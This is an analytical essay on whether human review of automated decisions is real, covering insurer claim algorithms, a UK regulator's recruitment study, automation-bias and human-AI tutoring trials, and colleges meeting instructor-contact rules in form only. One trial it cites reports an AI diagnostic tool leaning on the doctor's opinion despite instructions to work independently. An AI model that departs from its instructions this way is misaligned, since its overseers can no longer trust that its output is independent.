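Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim is still the clearest timing evidence in any of these disputes. The company replied that its system, PxDx, is simple sorting technology rather than AI. PxDx checks whether Cigna pays for the test or procedure on a claim given the patient's diagnosis. Cigna added that the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't prevent anyone from getting care, although it can leave the patient with a bill.

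This defence has some merit. If the reviewer only has to check whether a diagnosis appears on a list, a second is long enough. A doctor might also have spent an hour deciding which diagnoses justify a certain test and then applied that decision to 3,000 identical claims, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim.

The defence explains the speed, but it also means the doctor had almost nothing to decide about the patient. A list can show that doctors don't normally order a test for a certain diagnosis, but not that this patient had an unusual history that justified it. That history is in the file the doctors didn't open, and California's later insurance law requires a clinician to consider the patient's history.

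In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the Cigna members' lawsuit but let a claim for unpaid benefits continue, partly because the members had plausibly alleged that an algorithm determined medical necessity when their insurance plan promised that a medical director would. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling didn't establish how the doctors had worked.

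### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a similar claim based on different evidence. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which drew on records of earlier patients to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company used the predictions to cut off payment against doctors' advice. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer paid for 19 days of therapy in a nursing home then stopped, and his family spent about $150,000 on care over the following year.

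UnitedHealth says that nobody uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It says that the tool helps staff and families plan care, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan, and that doctors decide when to refuse coverage.

The most damaging evidence against this is a November 2023 report by Ross and Herman for the health news site STAT, which described internal targets for naviHealth's case managers to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, the margin is less than five hours. A case manager who was allowed to recommend longer stays may still have been unable to do so often without missing the target. A doctor who signs the refusal afterwards adds little oversight if the case manager has already fitted the recommendation to the prediction.

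The lawsuit's most quoted figure is much weaker evidence. The complaint alleges an error rate above 90 percent, based on the share of appealed refusals that are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals are good evidence of 180 mistakes, but patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many of the 99,800 unappealed refusals were wrong.

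In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he let the breach of contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had told patients in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, and the court could examine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on anyone's entitlement to Medicare benefits. The surviving claims then moved to discovery, which requires the company to hand over relevant documents. The insurer Humana faces a separate suit in Kentucky over its use of the same tool.

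In both American cases, the patients got past the first stage partly because the insurer had promised in writing that a human would make the decision. An insurer could respond by employing more doctors to read files, or by removing the promise from its documents.

### The UK study of recruitment

*Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 study by the UK regulator, the ICO, covered employers who had volunteered, and the ICO describes it as engagement rather than an audit or investigation. It nevertheless gives the most detailed public account of what employers offer as evidence that a person took part.

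The ICO's *Introduction* describes the method. During 2025 officials contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use automated recruitment tools. They found these employers through web searches and customer case studies on toolmakers' websites, then checked privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. They held video meetings with 16 and corresponded with 21. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and officials received risk assessments and records of data processing.

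Officials concluded that 16 of the employers were probably making solely automated decisions. (These are not necessarily the same 16 who attended meetings.) All 16 agreed to act on the regulator's recommendations, and officials asked them for further information to show that they were doing so.

Officials sought out companies that used these tools, so the figure of 43 percent (16 out of 37) is not an estimate for British employers as a whole. Some employers had already stopped using the tools, so the share among those still using them may have been higher. The ICO's *Key findings* explains that officials did not examine what happened to applicants.

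Employers typically offered as evidence that hiring managers had to review candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and that they selected people for the next stage by hand. The ICO found this insufficient because employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when applications piled up. Officials often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of weaker candidates.

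In one case study in the report, a tool rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. She reads the green candidates' applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. She has the same access, training and authority for all three groups, and she clicks on every rejection herself. The regulator counts the red rejections as solely automated because she hasn't considered those applications.

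The volume of job applications makes it hard for a person to review each one. In one example, a company gets about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. The ICO noticed that efficiency and human involvement conflicted most when employers rejected people, which is where a company saves the most time by not reading applications.

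Software can still reject some applicants without any review. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives the example of an applicant who is automatically rejected for answering "no" to a question about the right to work in the UK. The regulator doesn't regard this as an automated decision, because the tool only applies a fixed rule that a person set beforehand. Cigna describes its code matching in much the same way. The comparison works only if the code list settles whether treatment is medically necessary, as the applicant's answer settles the right to work. It may not, because medical necessity can depend on the patient.

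The study's main weakness is that officials relied on descriptions, demonstrations and documents, which is presumably why they say employers were "likely" to be making automated decisions. A log of how often managers opened the answers of candidates rated red would have been better evidence, and could have shown that a careful employer did review them. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, which sells background checks, in which 37 percent of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely, rather than claiming human review.

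### When each signal misleads

Judges, regulators and claimants relied on different signs of human review. Any of these signs can make an idle reviewer look diligent, and most can also lead to the opposite mistake.

| Signal | Where it mattered | An idle reviewer passes if... | A diligent reviewer fails if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Cigna | The clock runs while nobody is reading | The question is simple, or one decision settles many identical cases |
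| Information seen | UK recruitment | The file is available but unopened | One document answers the question |
| Authority | UnitedHealth | Targets or managers discourage its use | The reviewer can't reverse the result but can stop it and refer it to someone who can |
| Reasons given | Uber | Software or a template supplies them | The company withholds them to protect its fraud checks |
| Changes made | SCHUFA, UnitedHealth | The reviewer changes a few results at random | The machine is nearly always right |
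| Contact with the person | Uber | The call comes after the decision | The records leave nothing to ask |

The information available to a reviewer is the signal that companies can most easily document in advance, since a screenshot of the dashboard shows what a manager could have read. An inspector also needs the access log to see whether anyone opened the documents. The source of the information matters too, because a fraud investigator who sees only the trip data that triggered the alert won't learn about the closed road, even by reading every page.

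Formal authority alone is weak evidence of human review, and an inspector would learn more from the targets reviewers have to meet. Uber's rule that two employees had to agree may not be a stronger safeguard than one reviewer with full authority, because each employee can assume that the other has checked.

A reviewer's reasons are useful evidence if they contain something the reviewer couldn't have copied from the machine. Uber interviewed one of the four drivers and told that driver what he or she had done wrong, while its messages to the other three gave no details. But a specific reason is still weak evidence if the software already had the details. "Unusual route on 4 March" could come straight from an alert. "The driver said the road was closed, but the council has no record of a closure" shows that somebody asked a question and checked the answer, unless the company invented it. An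 inspector can phone the driver to find out.

An override rate doesn't show which overrides were right. Reversals on appeal identify mistakes, but only among people who complained, and they show what the second reviewer did. If the first reviewer had approved all 180 refusals later reversed in the UnitedHealth example, an inspector would have good reason to look at that reviewer's other files.

Even when the average time per case is plausible, an inspector could compare how long a reviewer spends on easy and difficult cases. If one reviewer takes 20 seconds over a one-page claim and 15 minutes over a 60-page one, while another takes four minutes over each, the second may well have the higher average, because most claims are short. But the second reviewer spends only four seconds a page on the 60-page claim, and someone who was reading the files would take longer over the long ones.

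## Whether the person makes a difference

A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a 60-page claim is clearly working, but the patient doesn't necessarily get a better decision. If genuine involvement doesn't improve results, inspectors who check for it are only preserving a formality. Researchers have often tested whether human involvement improves results when people review a machine's output, but less often when people teach.

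### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation, and medical researchers later found it in hospitals. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI advice about infectious diseases, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a quarter of cases and gave some patients unnecessary drugs.

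*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The results show that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but they don't predict accuracy in a clinic, because no hospital would buy software that was wrong that often.

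Such experiments concentrate on bad suggestions. In ordinary use most suggestions are right, so a fair test has to count the help as well as the harm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments using Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A g of 0.5 means that the average performer in one group does better than about 69 percent of the other group.

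People working with a machine did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the result depended heavily on whether the person or the machine was better. The combination outperformed people working alone when they were better than the machine (g = 0.46), but when the machine was better, adding a person made the results worse than the machine's own (g = −0.54).

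*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in which judges could overrule an algorithm. When they did, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. All of the judges had full authority to disagree with the algorithm, so authority can't explain why some did better than others.

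### Recruiters and lenders with biased software

Lawmakers often expect a human reviewer to stop software from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested this for the European Commission's research centre. The researchers measured the effort and trustworthiness of about 500 people in a laboratory and used the data to train two recommendation systems. One was built only for accuracy and ended up favouring men and Germans, while the other was designed to ignore gender and nationality. About 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany then chose whom to hire or lend to, some with a system's advice and some without.

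Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that the professionals followed the software's advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. They didn't follow it blindly, but their disagreement did not filter out the discrimination. The accuracy-only system introduced a bias against women. With the fair system, the professionals' choices showed less gender bias but were still affected by their own prejudices. In interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

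In a smaller American experiment, 528 people picked three of five job applicants to interview, with advice from a simulated AI. The four qualified applicants had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that participants followed racially biased recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. The experiment was a severe test because equal credentials made the advice hard to reject on merit, but a recruiter with many similar applications is in much the same position.

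### Doctors with language models

Most of the best recent trials involve doctors, because researchers can score a diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to the language model GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

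One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a version that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. In a trial with 70 doctors, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, against 75 percent with conventional resources. The new design helped the doctors, but neither AI-assisted group's score differed significantly from the 87 percent the AI scored alone, so the trial didn't show that adding a doctor improved on the AI.

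Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using 420 mostly newer papers, and found similar results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments varied so much that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular clinic or bank.

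### What helps a reviewer

Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer is a popular remedy, and Green considers it promising. Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage in it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored almost 9 points higher. But the AI was usually right, so seeing it early mostly meant seeing a good answer early. Deciding first is supposed to protect people from wrong answers, and this trial wasn't designed to test that. (The protection may also need to work in the other direction. When the AI saw the doctor's opinion first, it appeared to lean on it, despite instructions to work independently.)

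Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Physicians who had answered correctly kept their answer 65 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. That is much better than the radiologists did, but the experiments differ too much to attribute the gap to answering first alone.

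The evidence for giving reviewers information the machine lacks is more encouraging, though mostly indirect. In the diagnosis trials, the doctor and the AI had the same written case, so the doctor could add only a second opinion on the same facts. A doctor who can examine the patient, or a fraud investigator who can phone the driver, can contribute more. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they warn that such experiments may differ in other ways. The Parliament Magazine cites British child-welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. Staff in that field often know things about a family that are missing from the data.

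Time matters because checking takes attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found in a 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when other things occupy their attention. In a trial of patient-care decisions described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but also took longer, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra thought.

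Feedback should help, since most reviewers never learn which of their decisions were wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, but they didn't test this. Airport screeners get feedback within seconds, and their scores rose over four years, though perhaps partly because they came to recognize the images.

### What doesn't help

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes isn't enough to ensure they catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult correct AI recommendations for six cases. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six, and their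 diagnostic accuracy was 14 points lower. Automation bias doesn't explain the whole gap, because those physicians also lacked good advice on three cases. The researchers would have needed a third group with no AI to separate the two effects.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI explanations help people. Jabbour and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that wrong suggestions misled both tutors and members of the public, with or without explanations. But Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations.

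Chanda and colleagues' results suggest how both can be true. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the right answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34 percent if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer 35 percent of the time if they thought a source supported the AI, and 92 percent if they didn't, though these two figures come from only 48 decisions. An explanation makes advice more persuasive, which raises average accuracy when most of the advice is good but makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

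High volume makes those errors even harder to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which AI-written clinical summaries contained an invented statement in 1.47 percent of cases and an omission in 3.45 percent. A doctor who checks 60 summaries a day would encounter about one invented statement and two omissions among dozens of accurate, complete summaries. The article also describes a court case in which a lawyer filed a document citing non-existent cases and the trial judge relied on them.

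Some evidence suggests that real clinics are less prone to this than laboratories. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. The researchers could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of specialists without the chatbot, so the specialists were probably not copying the assessment. But that comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

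### Instructor contact in online courses

Teaching is harder to study this way, because researchers can rarely assign students to courses with and without an active instructor. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Oriented Instructional Practices Show Promise in Enhancing Overall Performance*, surveyed 369 online instructors at community colleges in one American state and linked their answers to about 10,000 enrolments. They combined six kinds of interaction into one index, which covered students' contact with each other and the material as well as with the instructor. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with grades 0.05 standard deviations higher and a pass rate 2 percentage points higher.

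Those gains are small, and contact with instructors about the subject matter showed almost no link with grades or passing when considered separately. This contact included feedback on assignments, answers in discussion forums and live sessions, which resemble the acts on the federal list. Instructors' practical contact, such as reminders and help with staying on track, was linked to students re-enrolling the next term. Reaching out to struggling students mattered most for Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented students. Their pass rate was on average 13 points below that of other students, and the gap was about 4 points narrower for each one-unit increase in outreach.

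Feedback may still matter. Almost all of these instructors said they gave it every week or two, so Xu and colleagues couldn't see what happens when instructors don't. They also relied on instructors' own reports from 2019, fewer than one in five of those invited took part, and more generous graders may also be more sociable. Researchers who instead inspected 23 online courses at two community colleges found that only one of four course design features, the quality of personal interaction, predicted grades. Glazier (2016), whom Xu and colleagues cite, found higher grades and fewer dropouts where instructors built personal rapport with students.

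This fits poorly with how the federal rule treats contact. Auditors gave WGU no credit for its student mentors' regular calls about study habits, but those calls may have done more to keep students enrolled than a webinar on accounting would have.

### AI tutors with and without people

Software can now teach some subjects about as well as a person can. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared one hour of AI tutoring with one hour of live human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. In an analysis of 2,383 students, those with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than those with no tutoring. Students with a human tutor gained only 0.6 points more than those with an AI tutor, a difference small enough to count as equivalent by the researchers' chosen test. The researchers established equivalence for mathematics but not for the verbal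 section. The cheapest AI cost 7 cents a session, against a market rate of $75 an hour for a human tutor.

The company Handshake AI ran this study and tested the AI under favourable conditions. Students came for a single hour, and the researchers excluded those who didn't finish or made little effort. A college course lasts months, and many students stop doing the work.

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which 355 primary-school pupils had scheduled time with an AI reading tutor for 14 to 31 weeks. Nearly half of the pupils who worked alone never used it, and average use in that group was 2 to 5 minutes a week. Pupils who sat with a person who encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but didn't teach reading, read 71 to 80 percent more stories than those who worked alone. Their reading scores didn't improve, probably because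 they still used the software far less than the recommended 30 minutes a week.

Human help has coincided with larger gains where pupils already used the software. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) followed 635 pupils who practised mathematics with an AI tutor alone in the autumn and with remote human tutors added in the spring. Time on task rose by 25 percent, skills mastered by 36 percent and growth on a standardised test by 61 percent. Pupils may work differently in spring for other reasons, so a randomised trial would be more convincing. The paper cites one by Bhatt and colleagues, in which tutors taught half their pupils in person while the other half used software, and the two groups swapped on alternate days. Pupils gained 0.23 standard deviations over ordinary schooling. An earlier trial with a human tutor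 every day produced a gain of 0.26, but the alternating model cost 30 percent less.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 British pupils in which human tutors checked every message an AI tutor drafted before a pupil saw it. The human tutors approved 76 percent of the drafts with tiny changes or none. Pupils with the supervised AI solved 66 percent of new problems, compared with 61 percent for pupils with human tutors alone, though the difference could be due to chance. When the tutors later reviewed 3,617 drafts, they found five factual errors. Most of their edits dealt with pace and tone, for example when a pupil was losing patience with repeated questions. No group used the AI unsupervised, so the trial can't show whether those edits improved learning.

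J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes another trial, with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils, in which the software, Tutor CoPilot, advised the tutor instead. Pupils whose tutors used it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to 9 points more likely if their tutor was less experienced or had lower ratings, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*.

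### When genuine review makes decisions worse

A comparison based on Chanda and colleagues' published counts complicates the case for requiring human review. The physicians made 736 decisions, and the counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of them.

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 of 736 | 70.8% |
| Physicians who consider the AI's answer | 608 of 736 | 82.6% |
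| A reviewer who accepts every AI answer unread | 644 of 736 | 87.5% |

The physicians corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors. But in 67 cases where the AI was right, they finished with a wrong answer, usually because they kept their own. A reviewer who left every AI answer unchanged would have got 36 more right than the physicians did. A stronger AI would widen the gap. The same system running on GPT-5 answered 93 percent of a larger set of similar questions correctly. If physicians corrected its wrong answers and replaced its right ones with wrong ones at the same rates, accuracy would fall to about 86 percent.

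These were exam questions with one right answer, and the physicians couldn't examine anyone. Still, the result means a regulator can't assume that more intervention is better. If an insurer punished doctors for approving too quickly, they might review cases more carefully but make more wrong decisions.

Defenders of oversight reply that it has purposes besides accuracy on ordinary cases. A patient who appeals needs somebody who can hear new facts and change the result. This reviewer sees only disputed cases, often with information the software never had, and those are the cases where people are most likely to improve on the software. Somebody also has to explain a decision and answer for it, but they can do that without changing decisions that were right.

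The reply about rare failures matters most for accuracy itself, because an average over typical cases leaves out the days when the software breaks. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions a day, 250 days a year, and reviewers' mistaken changes add a net five errors a day, or 1,250 a year. Then a faulty update causes 300 extra wrong refusals a day, which nobody would notice for ten days without reviewers. Reviewers who stop it after the first day prevent 2,700 errors, about as many as their mistakes add in two years.

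But catching the faulty update doesn't require a person to approve every case. Someone who rechecked 40 random decisions a day would find about 12 extra errors on the day of the update, and could stop the system without reviewing the other 960. Reviewers who approve outputs all day might be slower to notice the errors, since they have learned to expect correct outputs. The argument therefore supports monitoring a system and being able to stop it more strongly than it supports requiring a signature on each decision.

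### What this means for the five views

The case for listing required acts is stronger for some acts than for others. The federal duty to monitor students and contact those in trouble has the best support, from both the college survey and the tutoring trials. The evidence for requiring a scheduled message about content is much weaker. A rule that gives no credit for keeping students at work leaves out one of the main things people add to software, though negotiators had good reason to fear that colleges would count empty check-ins as teaching.

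Reviewers probably need power, knowledge and time to be useful, but meeting these conditions does not guarantee useful review, as shown by the bail judges, who had the power, and the Pakistani physicians, who had the training. The most promising requirement is that reviewers have access to relevant information that the software did not use, and California's text comes closest to requiring this.

These experiments provide the clearest case for testing, because one judge in ten improved on the algorithm and nobody could have identified those judges from their job title. A test, whether it uses seeded cases or another measure, also has to include the machine working alone. People do better with most decent software than without it, so without this comparison a firm could truthfully report that improvement and never find out that its staff make the software's decisions worse.

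People who would judge services by results can cite the GRE trial as evidence that a ban on AI instruction may keep prices higher without protecting learning. They can also cite the reading trials, since a school that bought the software and left children alone with it would fail a test of results even if every child had an account. For individual decisions, though, judging by results would often lead a provider to remove the human reviewer, and the provider would then need another way to handle appeals and sudden failures.

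Those who want to reserve work for people can no longer argue from accuracy alone. The diagnosis trials don't weaken the argument that patients are owed a person's attention, but those who make it should admit that reserving the work for people may mean worse decisions for some patients.

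## Whether a precise rule is easier to evade than a vague one

Even if lawmakers required a person only where one improves a service or where people are owed one, providers would still have reason to avoid the cost. They can do the minimum a rule requires or decide that it doesn't apply to them. A precise rule, such as "contact every student once a fortnight", makes the exact minimum clear. A vague rule, such as "interact substantively", doesn't, but providers are usually the first to interpret it, and few choose an interpretation that goes against their own interests.

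The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules cost more to write, while vague standards cost more to apply because someone must interpret them in each case. That favours precision for online courses and job applications, which are numerous and resemble each other. But several recent cases suggest that evasion depends at least as much on who applies the wording and what they can do about a breach as on how precise the wording is.

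### Maestro's AI tutor

Maestro College is a career college in Dallas that was called Peloton College until 2025. NCES's *College Navigator*, a federal database, lists it under the old name, with 61 students and a student-to-faculty ratio of 20 to 1. According to Maestro College's *2026-2027 Catalog* (2026), a technology-training company called Masterschool became a part-owner in March 2025. The college then added a 90-week degree in AI software engineering that costs $29,900. Students take it online, at times they choose.

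The Maestro Education Group owns 20 percent of the college. In December 2025 it also bought all of Bottega University in Utah and renamed it Maestro University. The group describes its approach as "powered by AI, free to start" in Maestro's *About us*. On Maestro's *Financial Aid* page, it offers scholarships that cover any tuition left after grants, along with "24/7 AI-powered academic support".

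A college that makes such an offer depends largely on the grants, so it has a strong reason to keep teaching costs low. Suppose a college collects $7,000 a year in grants for each of 1,000 online students, or $7 million. Maestro College promises one instructor for every 30 students in its lecture classrooms, but only in traditional and hybrid programmes. At that ratio, 1,000 online students would need 34 instructors, costing about $2.4 million a year at $70,000 each. A college that used software instead could keep most of that money.

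*The AI College* (2026), an investigation by New America, a think tank that has long argued for stricter rules on for-profit colleges, accuses Maestro University of replacing instructors with a chatbot. It also alleges policy failures and possible breaches of the law, and reports widespread frustration among students.

Under the federal interaction rule, a course taught only by a chatbot is a correspondence course. If Maestro College still had 61 students, all in properly taught courses, enrolling another 61 in correspondence courses would bring it to the 50 percent limit and end its federal aid. But the rule is a condition of federal aid, and Maestro University wasn't receiving any. It had applied to join the aid programmes but withdrew its application in July 2026.

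An inspector who relied on Maestro College's catalogue could easily reach the wrong conclusion about its teaching. The entry for the AI degree is labelled "Asynchronous Distance Education", but it says students will complete every course "via synchronous online delivery of classes". The same phrase appears in the entry for the cybersecurity degree, which does have live classes, so somebody probably copied it. Live teaching is one of the five activities in the federal definition, and the phrase implies that every course in the AI degree has a live instructor.

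The attendance records could mislead an inspector too. To stay enrolled for a ten-week term, an online student has to complete an academic activity in weeks 1, 4, 5 and 10. "Interactive computer-assisted instruction" qualifies, as it does under the federal definition of academic engagement. The college's policy is to record an instructor's name with each activity. A student could work only with software all term and still have four entries that name an instructor.

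### What the accreditors found

The Council on Occupational Education accredited Maestro College, and the Distance Education Accrediting Commission (DEAC) accredits Maestro University. DEAC (2026) set out both cases in a letter to the university dated 17 July 2026.

The Council sent Maestro College a notice of apparent deficiency on 10 March and continued it on 31 March. On 10 June it continued the notice again and ordered the college to show cause why it should keep its accreditation. On 14 July it announced that it would revoke the accreditation, subject to appeal. DEAC refers to "serious compliance deficiencies" at the college but doesn't list them, so its account doesn't establish that the Council acted because of the AI tutor.

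DEAC had learned of the sanctions against the college while reviewing the university's change of ownership. On 9 July it voted to require the university to show cause as well.

| Who | Which college | What it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New America | Maestro University | Teaching by chatbot, possible breaches of the law, student complaints | Allegations by a think tank |
| Council on Occupational Education | Maestro College | "Serious compliance deficiencies", in DEAC's words | Revocation announced in July 2026, subject to appeal |
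| DEAC | Maestro University | Ownership, integrity and public statements | Still accredited; review due in January 2027 |

Only New America's allegations are clearly about whether people taught the students. DEAC's main complaint was that the owner had made inaccurate and possibly deceptive statements about how its two colleges were connected. It had also received a complaint that the group was moving the college's online students to the university to get around the Council's order. The university denied having any such plan. (The college's catalogue does include an agreement on transferring credits to the university.)

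The group's leaders apologised, but they removed everything about the relationship from the public website rather than correcting the statements. By 8 July a visitor needed a login to read about it. The public website would then no longer have violated a rule that banned particular misleading claims. DEAC applied a broad standard that requires owners to have "sound reputations, a record of integrity, and ethical conduct", and it counted the removal against them. The vague wording was harder to evade here because a sceptical outsider was interpreting it.

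Broad standards can be unfair. DEAC's case against the university rests partly on what another accreditor found at a different college, in which the university's owner has a minority stake. A university with excellent teaching could lose its accreditation on such evidence.

The standard also did little to establish who was teaching. DEAC gave the university until 1 December to send documents on its disclosures to students, its plan for compliance, its finances, its strategy and its authorisation to operate in other states. It did not specifically ask who teaches the students. The closest it came was to demand evidence that the university's adaptive tutoring technology "can outperform traditional universities", as the university claims on its home page. A university could in principle supply that evidence without employing any instructors.

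### One professor with 1,100 students

Some of the qualified people who teach online courses at California's community colleges have taken on far more students than any one college knew about. For *Why Students Might Lose Access to Financial Aid* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, reporters matched public payroll records and found that 72 professors taught at five or more community college districts or public universities in 2024. Their median pay was about $190,000. The highest earner made nearly $800,000 from nine districts and two universities, and had about 1,100 students in 30 classes in autumn 2026.

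A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, which leaves this professor about 2.2 minutes a week for each student, including marking, preparation, email and live teaching. An 80-hour week would leave about 4.4 minutes.

The professor's teaching load doesn't prove a breach of the federal rule. Suppose the professor tried to meet the definition in a 15-week term of 600 working hours, and held one weekly office hour at each of the 11 institutions, shared by all the classes there.

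| Task | Hours per term |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes of specific comments on two assignments per student | 367 |
| One office hour a week at each of 11 institutions | 165 |
| Twenty minutes of help for the one student in five who falls behind | 73 |
| Total | 605 |

A very well-organised professor could therefore come close to satisfying the definition in a normal working week, with no time left to prepare a lesson. The professor might also reuse material between classes, work evenings or have help with marking. A professor who works those hours alone can give each student at most 2.2 minutes of individual attention on average. That is too little for a weekly conversation with every student, but the federal rule doesn't require one.

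California did have a precise rule about workload. A part-time instructor can teach only about three classes per district each semester. The limit applies to each district separately, so the professor could comply with it everywhere and still reach 30 classes. The rule was designed to separate temporary staff from those with stronger employment rights, not to guarantee students a share of an instructor's time.

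Each district saw only its own part of the load. An instructor who taught only three average-sized classes would have about 110 students and could give each student 22 minutes a week, which no single payroll office would find suspicious. The state doesn't know how many part-time instructors it has, because its figures often count the same person once for each college. Sonya Christian, the chancellor of the community colleges, acknowledged the "absence of a systematic way" to track people who work at several campuses or across the three public systems. The reporters had only 2024 payroll data, so even their method would have revealed the load only long after the classes had ended.

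Christian began a review of whether the colleges comply with state, federal and accreditation standards. She also warned against treating faculty as wrongdoers for teaching at more than one college, as she had once taught at more than one herself to pay the rent. Mac Powell, the head of the colleges' accreditor, said he had written to every college in the story and was less interested in how much each person teaches than in "the education that students get".

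Powell is right that workload isn't the same as quality, but checking workload is an easy way to decide where to look. An accreditor that knew the total could start with the 72 professors, choose 20 of each professor's students, and check what contact those 1,440 students had received. Without the total, it would have to search every online course in the state.

### Contacts that involve no teaching

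Most colleges that meet an interaction rule in form only can do so with the messaging tools in their ordinary course software, and don't need a chatbot or a professor with 11 employers.

Suppose an instructor with 1,100 students writes 15 weekly template messages about the course content, spending 20 minutes on each, and the software inserts each student's first name. The instructor spends five hours in total, and the system logs 16,500 contacts. An instructor who spent the same five hours on ten-minute phone calls would log 30. A college that ranked its staff by contacts would conclude that the first instructor was 550 times as active as the second.

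Some colleges treat such counts as management information, which is harmless unless somebody uses them as evidence. Once instructors know the count matters, they have a reason to split one useful message into three, or to post "Great point!" under every contribution to a discussion. A count can still identify an instructor who made no contact at all, but above zero it mostly measures how well someone uses the software.

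An inspector could discard identical messages, but a language model can now personalise every one, just as it can write an instructor's comments on assignments. The inspector might notice that an account released 37 sets of comments in two minutes, but the college could set the software to release one set every 15 minutes.

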